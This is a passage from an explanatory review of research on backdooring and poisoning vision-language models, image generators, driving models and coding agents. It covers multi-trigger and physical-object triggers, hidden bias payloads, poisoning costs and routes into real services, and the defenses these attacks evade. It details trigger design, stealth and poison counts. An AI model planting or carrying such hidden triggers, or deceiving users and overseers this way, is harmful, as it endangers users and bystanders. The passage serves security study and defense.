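Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rates for questions to the short answers, which leave little room for a long addition. By default, they also trained the backdoor with a request to describe the picture, so short questions were less similar to the training prompt. The false trigger rate on clean pictures never exceeded 4%.

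The attack relied on changing the image encoder. With the encoder frozen, its success rate fell from 98% to 26% for a replaced word and from 100% to 48% for added text. This fits the finding in *VL-Trojan* that a frozen encoder may barely register a small patch.

An attacker might use a logo to target the owners of a branded product, but the experiment does not establish that this would work. Software pasted the same logo at the same size into the lower right corner of every triggered picture. A logo on someone's shoes or laptop would vary in size, angle and lighting, and other objects might partly cover it.

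A watermark is a more realistic trigger, because some apps stamp the same mark in the same place on every picture. The attack succeeded 94% of the time when it replaced a word and 96% when it added text. An attacker who used a popular app's watermark as the trigger could target that app's users without altering their pictures, but would miss anyone who cropped out the watermark.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a defense that distorts each picture and then restores it with an image generator. This reduced the success rate of the attack that replaces a word from 98% to 22% with the logo and from 94% to 39% with the watermark. A plain patch was harder to remove and still worked 66% of the time. Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean pictures quickly weakened the attack that adds text, but the attack that replaces a word still succeeded 90% of the time after five passes through the data.

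### Several groups in one model

One model can contain several backdoors, each with its own trigger and payload. If each group's inputs contained a different trigger, the model could insult one group, advertise to another and give a third wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues put three triggers (a logo, a watermark and a patch) in one model, and the attacks had success rates of 89% to 100%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) describe *MTAttack* as the first work on multi-trigger attacks against models that take images and text, although Yuan and colleagues had already published their three-trigger test. *MTAttack* uses up to four triggers and examines cases where the model recognizes that a trigger is present but produces a different trigger's payload, a problem that doesn't arise with a single backdoor.

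Its remedy is to design the triggers together, each as a faint pattern over the whole picture. The attacker adjusts the patterns so that the image encoder gives similar vectors to all pictures with the same trigger, and clearly different ones to pictures with another trigger or none. This step requires access only to the encoder. The attacker then adds poisoned examples to the data that someone else uses for fine-tuning.

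The next table compares *MTAttack* with VL-Trojan and with Blended, an older method that mixes a faint picture into the whole image. Each method's model had four triggers and four payloads, and the test pictures came from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs. In each entry, the first number is the percentage of triggered pictures that produced the right payload, and the second is the percentage that produced another trigger's payload.

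| Model | MTAttack | VL-Trojan | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2 | 99.0 / 0.2 | 75.8 / 22.5 | 72.0 / 27.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.1 / 1.9 | 92.2 / 7.7 | 92.4 / 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.6 / 4.3 | 40.8 / 46.2 | 45.5 / 46.1 |

*MTAttack* had success rates of 95.6% to 99.4% with four triggers across both datasets and all three models. If each trigger belonged to a group of 1,000 people, its Qwen2.5-VL result would mean that about 956 people in a group got their own group's payload and about 43 got another group's. With VL-Trojan, more people would get another group's payload than their own.

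The same triggers can be used with different payloads. Wang, Pang and colleagues designed one set of triggers and trained Qwen2.5-VL to link them to false descriptions of people, false road signs, harmful behavior or website links. With four triggers, the success rate stayed between 94.6% and 96.8%. The backdoors also survived a filter that discarded the 20% of training examples that looked most suspicious. After further training on twice as much clean data as the attack had used, they still worked more than 80% of the time.

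Wang, Pang and colleagues suggest that attackers could use different triggers for different weather conditions in driving, or for different symptoms in medicine. They did not test either idea, or whether triggers could target groups of users. Their synthetic triggers are also poor substitutes for features that users supply themselves. An attacker can adjust a synthetic pattern until the encoder separates it from the others, but to distinguish the owners of two similar phones, the attacker would have to rely on whatever difference the encoder already detects.

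In a more realistic test, Yin and colleagues planted backdoors for cars, sandwiches and laptops in one LLaVA model, each with its own advertisement, and tried them on ordinary photographs. The average success rate was 98.0%, and 2.6% of replies that did not mention the objects contained an advertisement. But the three objects look very different, so the result is weak evidence about groups whose pictures resemble each other.

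Targeting more groups also makes the attack harder to hide. If each of four backdoors misfires on 1% of ordinary pictures, independently of the others, about 3.9% of ordinary pictures will produce a payload. *MTAttack* reports the quality of the captions for clean pictures, but not how many of those captions contained a payload. A person can also belong to two groups, and these experiments do not establish which payload would appear if a picture contained two triggers.

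### Mistakes that some users make more often

Users may differ in how they describe pictures as well as in what their pictures show. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* uses a mismatch between picture and text as the trigger, and names two groups who might activate the backdoor by accident. Children may call every tablet an iPad, and color-blind people may ask about a "red" object that is actually another color.

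At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoor succeeded on 91% to 100% of the test items across four models. But the researchers tried several mismatches for most items and counted a success if any of them worked. The chance that a single mistake would trigger the payload is therefore lower than these figures. At a lower poisoning rate, correct questions about color set off the backdoor up to 6.8% of the time.

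No children or color-blind people took part. The training examples did not reproduce their particular mistakes, so the backdoor should respond to anyone who names the wrong color. How selectively it targets color-blind users would depend on how much more often they misname colors than other people do, which the study did not measure.

### Objects beside the road

In driving, something in the surroundings can act as the trigger. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists earlier work by Han and colleagues that used physical objects to trigger backdoors in object detectors. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, extended this to models that process a road scene and recommend an action in words. The trigger caused the model to recommend sudden braking or acceleration.

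The researchers took 3,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and used image-editing software to add an object to each one. A language model then rewrote the normal answer for each image to include the dangerous action. They paired every altered image with the original and its normal answer. Without these pairs, the backdoored model gave the dangerous advice on at least 96% of images that did not contain the object.

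The first tests were digital. The same editing software added the objects to another 1,000 nuScenes images, with these success rates in percent:

| Object | LLaVA-1.5: brake | LLaVA-1.5: accelerate | MiniGPT-4: brake | MiniGPT-4: accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 89.3 | 87.6 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Balloon | 80.4 | 89.5 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Football | 70.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 66.4 |
| Rose | 67.6 | 70.1 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
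| Fire hydrant | 65.3 | 57.8 | 65.2 | 64.7 |

The false-trigger rate on unedited images was at most 3.7%. Accuracy on two standard visual question-answering benchmarks fell by less than half a point.

The clean images had not gone through the editing software, so a model could do well on this test by detecting traces of the software instead of the object. Ni and colleagues therefore also used photographs of real objects, which they took themselves or found online. LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration on 92 of 100 photographs of people holding a red balloon, so it had evidently learned to recognize the balloon itself. Allowing for chance, that result is consistent with a true rate of roughly 85% to 96%.

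The test used still photographs and the model answered in text, so it does not show whether the rest of a driving system would have followed the advice. The false-trigger rates come from ordinary nuScenes images, which probably contain few objects that resemble the balloon, such as a red ball or a round red sign. Ni and colleagues give a rate of 0.3% in their summary of the balloon result, but 1.1% for the same object and payload in their main table.

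With a balloon as the trigger, the attack targets the pedestrian carrying it, who is not a user of the system. Ni and colleagues point to the danger for children, who are more likely than adults to carry balloons or play with a football near a road. If the trigger were a traffic cone or fire hydrant, the attack would instead target a place and put everyone who drove past it at risk. An attacker could also put a cone wherever they wanted the backdoor to activate.

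Further training on 3,000 clean images from the cars' rear cameras reduced the football trigger's success rate to around zero. Ni and colleagues consider this too costly for companies that rely on outside models, but 3,000 images is a modest number for a company with a fleet of camera-equipped cars.

Clothing could select people more directly. *FlowHijack* suggests using a watch or a plaid shirt on someone near a robot as a trigger, along with objects such as a potted plant or an upside-down cup. In simulation, triggers of these two types had success rates of 57.8% to 100%. However, *FlowHijack* counted any failed task as a successful attack, and on the hardest set of tasks the backdoored robot failed about a fifth of the time even without a trigger. The upside-down cup was a fairly selective trigger, since a cup that was upright or on its side led to failure only about 10% of the time.

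### Graffiti and a question in another language

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, combine graffiti on a building or barrier near the road with a question in a language other than English, such as Chinese. In principle, an attacker could use this combination of triggers to target people who speak a certain language in a certain part of a city. In their tests, the payload was fixed text at the start of the model's answer.

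The researchers attacked two sizes of DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes, using data from DriveLM-nuScenes. An image generator added the graffiti to existing camera images in various styles and positions. They did not photograph real graffiti or test the attack on a road.

To find out what each trigger contributed, they also trained separate models with only one of them. The table gives success rates in percent.

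| Model and trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, graffiti only | 10 | 15 | 65 | 30.0 |
| Smaller model, language only | 60 | 95 | 100 | 85.0 |
| Smaller model, both | 75 | 85 | 100 | 86.7 |
| Larger model, graffiti only | 5 | 10 | 20 | 11.7 |
| Larger model, language only | 95 | 90 | 100 | 95.0 |
| Larger model, both | 75 | 95 | 100 | 90.0 |

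The language accounted for most of the attack's success. Adding graffiti raised the average success rate by less than two points on the smaller model and lowered it by five on the larger one. Differences of this size may be due to chance. Every success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each test used only about 20 triggered inputs, so two more successes would raise a rate from 85% to 95%.

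With both triggers, the false-trigger rate averaged 0.19% on the smaller model and zero on the larger one. The smaller model averaged 0.36% with the language trigger alone, so Wang, Liang and colleagues credit the graffiti with filtering out false triggers. The individual rates match one misfire among 180 or 190 clean inputs, so the two averages appear to differ by a single misfire over three tests.

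They also report that the attack improved the model's normal answers, which is true of some measures but not others. The scores below compare the model's answers on clean inputs with reference answers, and higher is better. Scores for the backdoored model are averages over the three poisoning rates.

| Measure | Smaller model: before → after | Larger model: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 (matching words) | 62.0 → 64.4 | 57.1 → 63.6 |
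| METEOR (matching words, including variants) | 34.5 → 35.2 | 34.3 → 34.7 |
| ROUGE-L (matching word sequences) | 72.0 → 70.1 | 70.7 → 69.1 |
| CIDEr (matching distinctive phrases) | 3.20 → 3.07 | 3.10 → 3.00 |

Wang, Liang and colleagues suggest that graffiti and translated questions teach the model to ignore irrelevant variation. But models with conventional image triggers also scored higher on BLEU-1 in most of their tests, so the improvement may come from the extra training. A developer who checked only BLEU-1 would think the model had improved, even though its CIDEr score fell slightly. These scores also don't measure whether the advice is safe.

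The larger uncertainty is whether the backdoor needs both triggers. Wang, Liang and colleagues say it activates only when graffiti and the other language appear together, but they do not report how the combined model responds to either one alone. Their training objective includes no negative samples, and in the earlier two-key experiments, models trained without them usually learned to respond to the text key regardless of the picture.

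Who is at risk depends on whether the backdoor needs both graffiti and a question in Chinese, or only the language. Suppose 2% of questions to a driving assistant are in Chinese and suitable graffiti is visible in 5% of scenes, independently of the language. A backdoor that needed both would activate on at most 0.1% of questions, all from Chinese speakers near graffiti. If the model had learned to respond to the language alone, the backdoor could activate on up to 2% of questions, 20 times as many, and would affect Chinese speakers wherever they drove.

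## Hidden bias in image generators

An image generator turns text into a picture, so a backdoor in it has a text trigger and a visual payload. Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of this research, uses an encoder to turn the prompt into vectors, which guide a second network as it gradually turns random noise into an image.

Some backdoors in image generators replace what the user asked for, such as by drawing a cat instead of a dog, a mistake anyone can see. Others change only details that the prompt left open. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, planted backdoors that added McDonald's branding to pictures of burgers, Starbucks branding to coffee and Coca-Cola branding to drinks. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*, used the same idea to change how people look in the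 pictures.

In one backdoor attack on image generators, the trigger is a pair of ordinary words in the same prompt. For example, when a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", the model draws a bald man in a red tie. Users type such words on their own, so the attacker doesn't have to add anything to the prompt.

### True captions that leave something out

Each poisoned example pairs a picture showing the attacker's chosen detail with a caption that contains both trigger words but doesn't mention the detail. The researchers made these pictures with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, by asking for the detail in the prompt. Other examples pair a picture without the detail with a caption that contains only one of the trigger words. They have the same purpose as the negative samples in a two-key attack.

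Developers often filter training data by checking that each picture fits its caption. This removes poisoned examples with false captions, such as a dog labeled as a cat, but the captions in this attack are accurate. About 78% of the generated pairs passed a similarity test that the creators of a large public dataset had used, and the researchers discarded the rest.

The attack is cheap because the attacker can use other generators to make the pictures. Naseh and colleagues estimate that 400 usable pictures cost $10 to $15, plus less than a dollar for a language model to write the prompts. The estimate excludes the computing cost of fine-tuning a generator, which an attacker can avoid by only posting the pictures online and hoping that a developer collects them.

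### Why the picture looks right

Let φ(*x*, *y*) equal 1 if picture *y* shows everything that prompt *x* asks for. The attacker wants the backdoored model to produce a picture *y*\* such that

$$
\varphi(x,y^{*})=1\quad\text{and}\quad z\in y^{*}
$$

where *z* is the attacker's detail. A user who compares the picture with the prompt is checking only the first condition. A request for a president writing a letter doesn't specify the president's hair, the tie or the color of the wall, so the model has to choose them. A false diagnosis can be compared with a correct one, but no hair color is the correct answer here.

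The bias becomes visible only across many pictures. In one experiment, a clean model drew a dark-skinned doctor for 18.2% of prompts containing "doctor" and "reading", and the backdoored model did so for 80.8%. One such picture is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. If each picture were independent of the others, the backdoored model would draw four dark-skinned doctors in a row 43% of the time, and the clean model would do so 0.1% of the time.

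A user who noticed the pattern would still need to know what the clean model normally draws, because clean generators are also biased. When Vice and colleagues gave gender-neutral prompts to the generator Kandinsky, the word "man" appeared 2,033 times in automatic captions of its pictures, and "woman" appeared 536 times. Someone who found skewed pictures might reasonably blame the ordinary training data.

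### How much the bias increased

Naseh and colleagues first repeated one short prompt 1,000 times for each backdoor. The attacker's detail appeared in 74% to 100% of the pictures, averaging about 94%. They then made 20 pictures from each of 300 prompts of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of pictures with the detail, first for a clean model and then for a backdoored one. The figures for one trigger word are averages of the results for each word alone. The first three rows are for Stable Diffusion XL and the others for the older Stable Diffusion 2.

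| Trigger words | Attacker's detail | One word: clean → backdoored | Both words: clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald with a red tie | 4.4 → 9.8 | 12.0 → 64.6 |
| Chinese, eating | Old person | 27.6 → 36.2 | 43.9 → 68.8 |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | 15.3 → 48.8 | 8.6 → 68.5 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | 19.9 → 21.7 | 13.5 → 50.2 |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | 13.2 → 32.6 | 18.2 → 80.8 |
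| Einstein, writing | Top hat | 6.6 → 9.9 | 6.9 → 47.4 |

With both words in the prompt, five of the six biases became roughly 4 to 8 times as common. The sixth, an old Chinese person, became only 1.6 times as common because the clean model already drew one 43.9% of the time.

A multiple depends more on how rare the detail was beforehand than on how strong the backdoor is. In another test, top hats became 190 times as common in images of Chinese people writing, rising from 0.23% to 43.7%. Dark skin became only about 5 times as common in images of doctors reading, but its share rose by more percentage points, from 13.2% to 72.3%.

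The researchers also simulated a developer who unknowingly collects poisoned pictures from the web. They mixed 400 of them into training sets of up to 200,000 pictures, so the poisoned share was as low as 0.2%. The bias rate remained well above the clean model's. Further training on up to 50,000 clean pictures reduced the bias but did not remove it.

### Words that trigger it by accident

On prompts with neither trigger word, the backdoored models stayed within two percentage points of the clean ones. But with only one of the two trigger words, "professor" or "cinematic", women appeared in 48.8% of pictures on average, compared with 15.3% for the clean model. Naseh and colleagues attribute this increase to "professor", so the backdoor partly responds to a single common word. Adding more clean examples with one trigger word reduced such errors.

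The smaller increases from single trigger words also matter, because prompts with one of the words are much more common than prompts with both. Suppose that out of every 10,000 prompts, 5 contain both "doctor" and "reading", 100 contain only "doctor", and 100 contain only "reading". At the measured rates, the backdoor would add about 3 pictures of dark-skinned people from prompts with both words and about 39 from prompts with only one. More than 90% of the pictures it changes would come from prompts that the attacker did not mean to affect.

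Words with similar meanings can also trigger the backdoor. When the researchers replaced "doctor" with "nurse" but kept "reading", 72.5% of the pictures had the attacker's detail, close to the 80.8% for the original pair. Replacing "reading" with "studying" gave 79.0%. The researchers do not report how often a clean model draws dark-skinned people for these prompts, so it is uncertain how much the backdoor contributed to these rates. Still, the high rates suggest that the model learned to respond to a topic more than to two exact words.

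### How the researchers tested stealth

The main evidence that the backdoor is hard to notice comes from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. For prompts with both trigger words, each backdoored model's average score was within 0.1 points of the clean model's, and typical scores were about 20.

CLIP is a weak test, though, because its score can stay almost the same when a backdoor changes a picture in a way that a person would spot at once. In *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which measures similarity on a scale 100 times smaller, a backdoor that replaced dogs with cats lowered the average score only from 0.321 to 0.305, and one that inserted an unrelated patch into the picture lowered it by just 0.0003.

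Naseh and colleagues support their claim that users would overlook the bias mostly by arguing that the pictures satisfy the users' prompts. They did not ask people whether the pictures looked suspicious. Human reviewers only checked the vision-language model that counted the biases, and agreed with it on 97.6% of 500 pictures for skin color and 90.4% for top hats.

The researchers also tried OpenBias, a tool that searches for biases without knowing the trigger. It uses a language model to suggest possible biases, generates pictures and checks how often each bias appears. In about 22,000 pictures from the model with the "doctor" and "reading" backdoor, race was not among the strongest biases the tool found. This was only one test of one backdoor, and few of the tool's prompts are likely to have contained both words, so the backdoor probably had little effect on the overall counts.

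### The people who type the words and the people portrayed

A backdoor triggered by "Chinese" and "eating" changes how Chinese people look in pictures, but the people who type those words may not be Chinese. A travel writer or restaurant owner of any background might ask for a Chinese person eating noodles. A Chinese user who wants a picture of a family dinner might type "family dinner", which has neither trigger word.

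The experiments measure how people are portrayed, and every bias rate is a share of pictures. The results are good evidence that an attacker can control the apparent age, sex or skin color of people in pictures. None of them compare one group of users with another, so they provide no direct evidence that an attacker can select which users receive those pictures.

To target a group of users, an attacker would need words that the group types much more often than other people do. Even a large difference may not be enough. If doctors make up 2% of users and ask ten times as often as everyone else for pictures of doctors reading, they will receive only 17% of the pictures affected by a backdoor that always works. The name of a local festival or a term from a specialized trade might work better, but these tests used only common words.

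A backdoored image generator may harm the people it portrays even if they never use it. They cannot easily discover the backdoor because they did not write the prompts and have no other pictures to compare. The person who typed the prompt may publish the picture without noticing the bias, which then affects whoever sees it. Naseh and colleagues leave the effect on people's beliefs to future work.

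Whether a change in portrayal is harmful also depends on its direction. The researchers classify the dark-skinned doctor as a racial bias but acknowledge the same technique could make pictures of some professions more representative. The 80.8% rate measures the attacker's control over the picture and does not measure harm.

Two other attacks do not depend on particular trigger words or single out a group of users by what they type. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) poisons training data so that logos appear in pictures without a text trigger, and its evaluation of stealth includes human judges. In *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) shift the vectors of many different prompts in the same direction to change, for example, the emotional tone of the pictures.

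### AutoDebias

The first defense built specifically for these hidden biases was published in Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*. It has two stages:

1. A vision-language model examines several pictures from the same kind of prompt and lists details that keep appearing although the prompt did not ask for them. It also suggests alternatives, such as a surgical cap for a doctor who always wears a bandana.
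2. The defender retrains the generator, using CLIP to reward the alternatives and penalize the suspicious detail. Ordinary training steps in between help to preserve picture quality.

Cai and colleagues planted 17 biases in Stable Diffusion 2 using Naseh and colleagues' method. Given ten pictures, the first stage of AutoDebias identified the bias with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for three pictures and 31.1% for OpenBias. But human annotators had first selected pictures that clearly showed the planted bias, so the test measures whether AutoDebias can identify a visible bias, which is easier than finding one in an unfamiliar model.

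The defender also has to try the right prompts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs, so testing each pair with ten pictures would take 500 million pictures. Knowing which topics an attacker might choose would shorten the search considerably.

AutoDebias may miss weaker biases even with the right prompt, because it counts a detail as a bias only if it appears at least 60 percentage points more often than expected. If the expected rate is the clean model's, only the dark-skinned doctor exceeded that threshold in the earlier experiment with varied prompts, with an increase of 62.6 points. The female professor was slightly below the threshold, at 59.9. Rates vary between samples of ten pictures, so AutoDebias might still detect some of the others.

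The second stage reduced the average bias rate from 86–90% to 11.8%, 15.7% or 20.4%, depending on which of three vision-language models was used to measure it. A simpler method that also used CLIP reduced it to 24–28%. Cowboy hats still appeared in 40–49% of pictures and fedoras in 40–60%, although Cai and colleagues describe the remaining bias as negligible. Measurements of the remaining racial bias varied widely between the three models, at 6.7%, 20.0% and 43.3%.

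A bias rate of 0% isn't always the right goal, because a clean generator draws some people of every age. Two of the three judges found that the age bias had fallen to 0%. The results do not include rates for an unpoisoned model, so it is unclear whether AutoDebias restored the normal mix or created a bias in the other direction.

### BlackMirror

AutoDebias has to retrain the generator, whereas BlackMirror needs only prompts and the resulting pictures. BlackMirror first compares each picture with its prompt. If something is extra or missing, it removes harmless parts of the prompt, generates five new pictures and checks whether the discrepancy persists. A real backdoor should produce the same effect as long as the trigger remains in the prompt.

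Across eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, BlackMirror detected an average of 95.4% of prompts that contained a trigger and wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean ones. UFID, an earlier method that also works from outside the model, detected 79.6% and wrongly flagged 48.8%. Half of the test prompts contained a trigger, which is far more than a real service would receive. If only 1% did, about 94% of BlackMirror's alarms would be false.

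The eight attacks replaced objects, inserted patches, changed the artistic style or produced one fixed picture. None introduced a hidden bias of the kind Naseh and colleagues planted. BlackMirror might detect a top hat as an extra object, but its checks do not cover a person's age or skin color.

Its test for persistence is also strict. The extra object must appear with an average confidence above 99.9% across the five pictures, so a prompt is cleared if even one picture lacks the object. If the pictures were independent, a bias that appears in 80.8% of pictures would show up in all five about 34% of the time, and one that appears in 47.4% about 2% of the time. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but raise more false alarms. For the backdoor that replaced dogs with cats, lowering the threshold to 90% raised the share of clean prompts flagged from 14.3% to 35.7%.

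### Newer generators

Naseh and colleagues also attacked the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3, a 2024 model with a substantially different architecture, and report that the bias rate rose in every category. Neither the attack nor either of the two defenses has been tested on a newer generator. Cai and colleagues used the newer FLUX model, but only to make poisoned pictures for Stable Diffusion 2, and Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on a model from 2022.

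The attack has therefore been shown to work on a newer design than either defense has. BlackMirror would be the easier of the two defenses to try on a current commercial generator, since it doesn't need the model's parameters and takes about 25 seconds per prompt, but it would first need a way to recognize changes in how people look.

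## How a backdoored model could reach the users of a real service

In most experiments so far, researchers planted a backdoor in their own copy of a model. To harm real users, an attacker also has to get the backdoor into a model that a service runs. There are five main ways to do this. Many of the attacks on particular groups assume more access than an outsider would have.

| Route | What the attacker needs | Attacks that assume it |
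|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web data | The ability to put text or pictures online | Hidden bias in image generators (Naseh and colleagues) |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | A way to add or alter examples in a developer's dataset | *TrojFair*, *MTAttack* |
| Tampered download | Control of a model, or part of one, that other people download | The two-key attack (Huang and colleagues), the poisoned connector, PFBA, *FIDA*, *BadLingual* |
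| Provider's own interface | Control of the service | *BadLingual*, the voice trigger (Krčo and colleagues) |
| Insider | Permission to change a company's data, training or model | The voice trigger |

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, describes a pipeline that combines two routes, in which poisoned data plants the backdoor and the supply chain then distributes it. A developer could collect poisoned pictures, train on them and publish the model without knowing that anything was wrong.

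### Poisoned pictures from the web

Developers train many image encoders on pictures and captions from the web, with little or no human review. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested attacks that only add to that data. They trained versions of CLIP on three million captioned pictures. With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the data, a backdoor triggered by a small patch worked about 50% of the time. Three poisoned pictures were enough to make the model give one particular picture a label of the attacker's choice 40% of the time. This attack needs no trigger, but it affects only the chosen picture.

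CLIP encoders later became a standard part of models such as LLaVA. Carlini and Terzis tested only classification, so their results don't show whether a language model connected to a poisoned encoder would inherit the backdoor.

Large picture collections are often lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever controls an address can change the picture after the list is published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker could gain control of some pictures by buying expired web domains. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way would cost roughly $60. That is about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million pictures, far more than the 300 in the earlier experiment. The 2023 study also looked for existing attacks of this kind and found none.

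### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Earlier research on language models had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor was designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

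At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Carlini and Terzis had similarly found that an image dataset five times as large was not much harder to poison.

Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether this finding holds for larger models or for more complex payloads, such as bypassing safety limits. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex backdoor in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a second experiment, they used a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and further training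 on clean text gradually weakened it.

A backdoor aimed at a group would probably need more examples, because the model also has to learn to behave normally for everyone else. With two negative samples for every positive one, as in Huang and colleagues' image tasks, 250 positive samples would mean a total of 750 altered examples. The number also depends on the type of trigger. In *BackdoorVLM*, the patch of noise needed more poisoned examples than the made-up word. No one appears to have measured how the number changes with model size when the trigger is a voice or a language.

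### Getting poisoned text past the filters

Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often this would work through public comment sections. They sampled about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers use. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced existing comments with poisoned text in their own copies of the pages, then ran these through the tools that developers use to extract and filter text. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

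$$
\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}}\times\underbrace{0.719}_{\text{extraction keeps them}}\times\underbrace{0.055}_{\text{filters keep the page}}\approx 0.13\%
$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the final dataset, although only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments. The estimate treats every comment section as open to the attacker, so moderators and login requirements would raise the number of pages needed. According to the same analysis, online advertisements would not work, because their content doesn't appear in the extracted text.

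One of the filters kept only pages that a classifier rated at least 65% likely to be in English. This would stop many backdoors aimed at speakers of other languages, because a backdoor triggered by German, for example, needs examples in German. A developer building a multilingual model would filter differently, and the concern that He and colleagues raised about weak filters for smaller languages would then apply.

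Graf and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on poisoned text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The resulting bias was general and needed no trigger. After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, but one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Larger models may be as easy to poison as small ones but lose more of the bias later.

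Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' experiment, but left about two-thirds of the false claims written in natural language. A subtle payload may therefore be more likely than an obvious one to reach the finished model.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than web collections, and developers often buy them from contractors or download them. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack's success rate hardly changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface. They note that attackers could infiltrate a contractor, but that its feasibility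 is less studied than that of poisoning the web.

Several attacks on multimodal models need at most a few hundred poisoned pictures, but some of them also assume that the attacker can do more than add data to the training set. Yin and colleagues, for example, changed the training loss.

Li and colleagues treat a public fine-tuning interface as a separate kind of access, because the attacker can upload data but never sees the model's parameters. Poisoned data normally affects only the version of the model belonging to the customer who uploaded it. To reach other people, the attacker would have to build an app on their own poisoned version, or get poisoned data into a dataset that another customer uploads.

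### Tampered downloads

An attacker who controls a published model can choose both the training objective and the data, and most of the group-targeted attacks require control of both. The download could be a whole model, an encoder, a connector, or an adapter, which is a small set of added parameters that changes how a model behaves.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Microsoft published two pieces of research on such tampering in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run an attacker's code. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues show that an attacker may not need to retrain the model.

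Zeng and colleagues edited neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that normally have almost no effect on its output. The edited neurons stay inactive until a trigger appears, then make the model write a command, which an agent would run with whatever permissions it has. The tests used a harmless command. The table shows how often two of the models wrote it when the trigger was present.

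| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions used | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 |

None of these four versions wrote the command in the trigger-free sessions the researchers checked. When Nemotron generated text freely, the false-trigger rate in one setup was 0.14%, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). The edited Qwen model's pass rate on a test of ordinary agent tasks fell from 46.6% to 42.1%. The success rates measure how often a model writes the command, not how often a complete attack would succeed.

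In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported that older methods of editing a model's parameters were much less effective on modern models. The Microsoft method later worked on all three recent models in its tests, so the earlier failures did not mean that modern models resist editing in general. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that AI agents can find traces of the edits, and TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* points out that comparing the edited file with the original exposes them directly.

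The trigger in this research is a string of text that can appear anywhere in what the model reads, including a program's output. Zeng and colleagues did not try to target a group of users, and it is untested whether a voice or a face could trigger a backdoor made by the same kind of edit.

### Providers and insiders

A dishonest provider has the least need for a backdoor because it has the most control over the service. It can identify users from their accounts, then send some of them to a worse model or add a hidden instruction to their conversations. Ordinary software can do this more reliably than a trained trigger. As in the hospital scenario, the main advantage of a backdoor would be to keep the targeting rule out of code that someone might inspect. Another advantage of Krčo and colleagues' voice trigger is that it can recognize a person speaking through someone else's account.

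An insider may have only part of this control. Someone who prepares training data can poison it, while someone allowed to change the finished model could edit it just before release. According to The Hacker News, an outsider with a stolen employee account or access to the systems that build and deploy the model could do the same. The insider route matters most for closed models, because the company never downloads a model file that an outsider could replace.

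### What a service tells the model about its users

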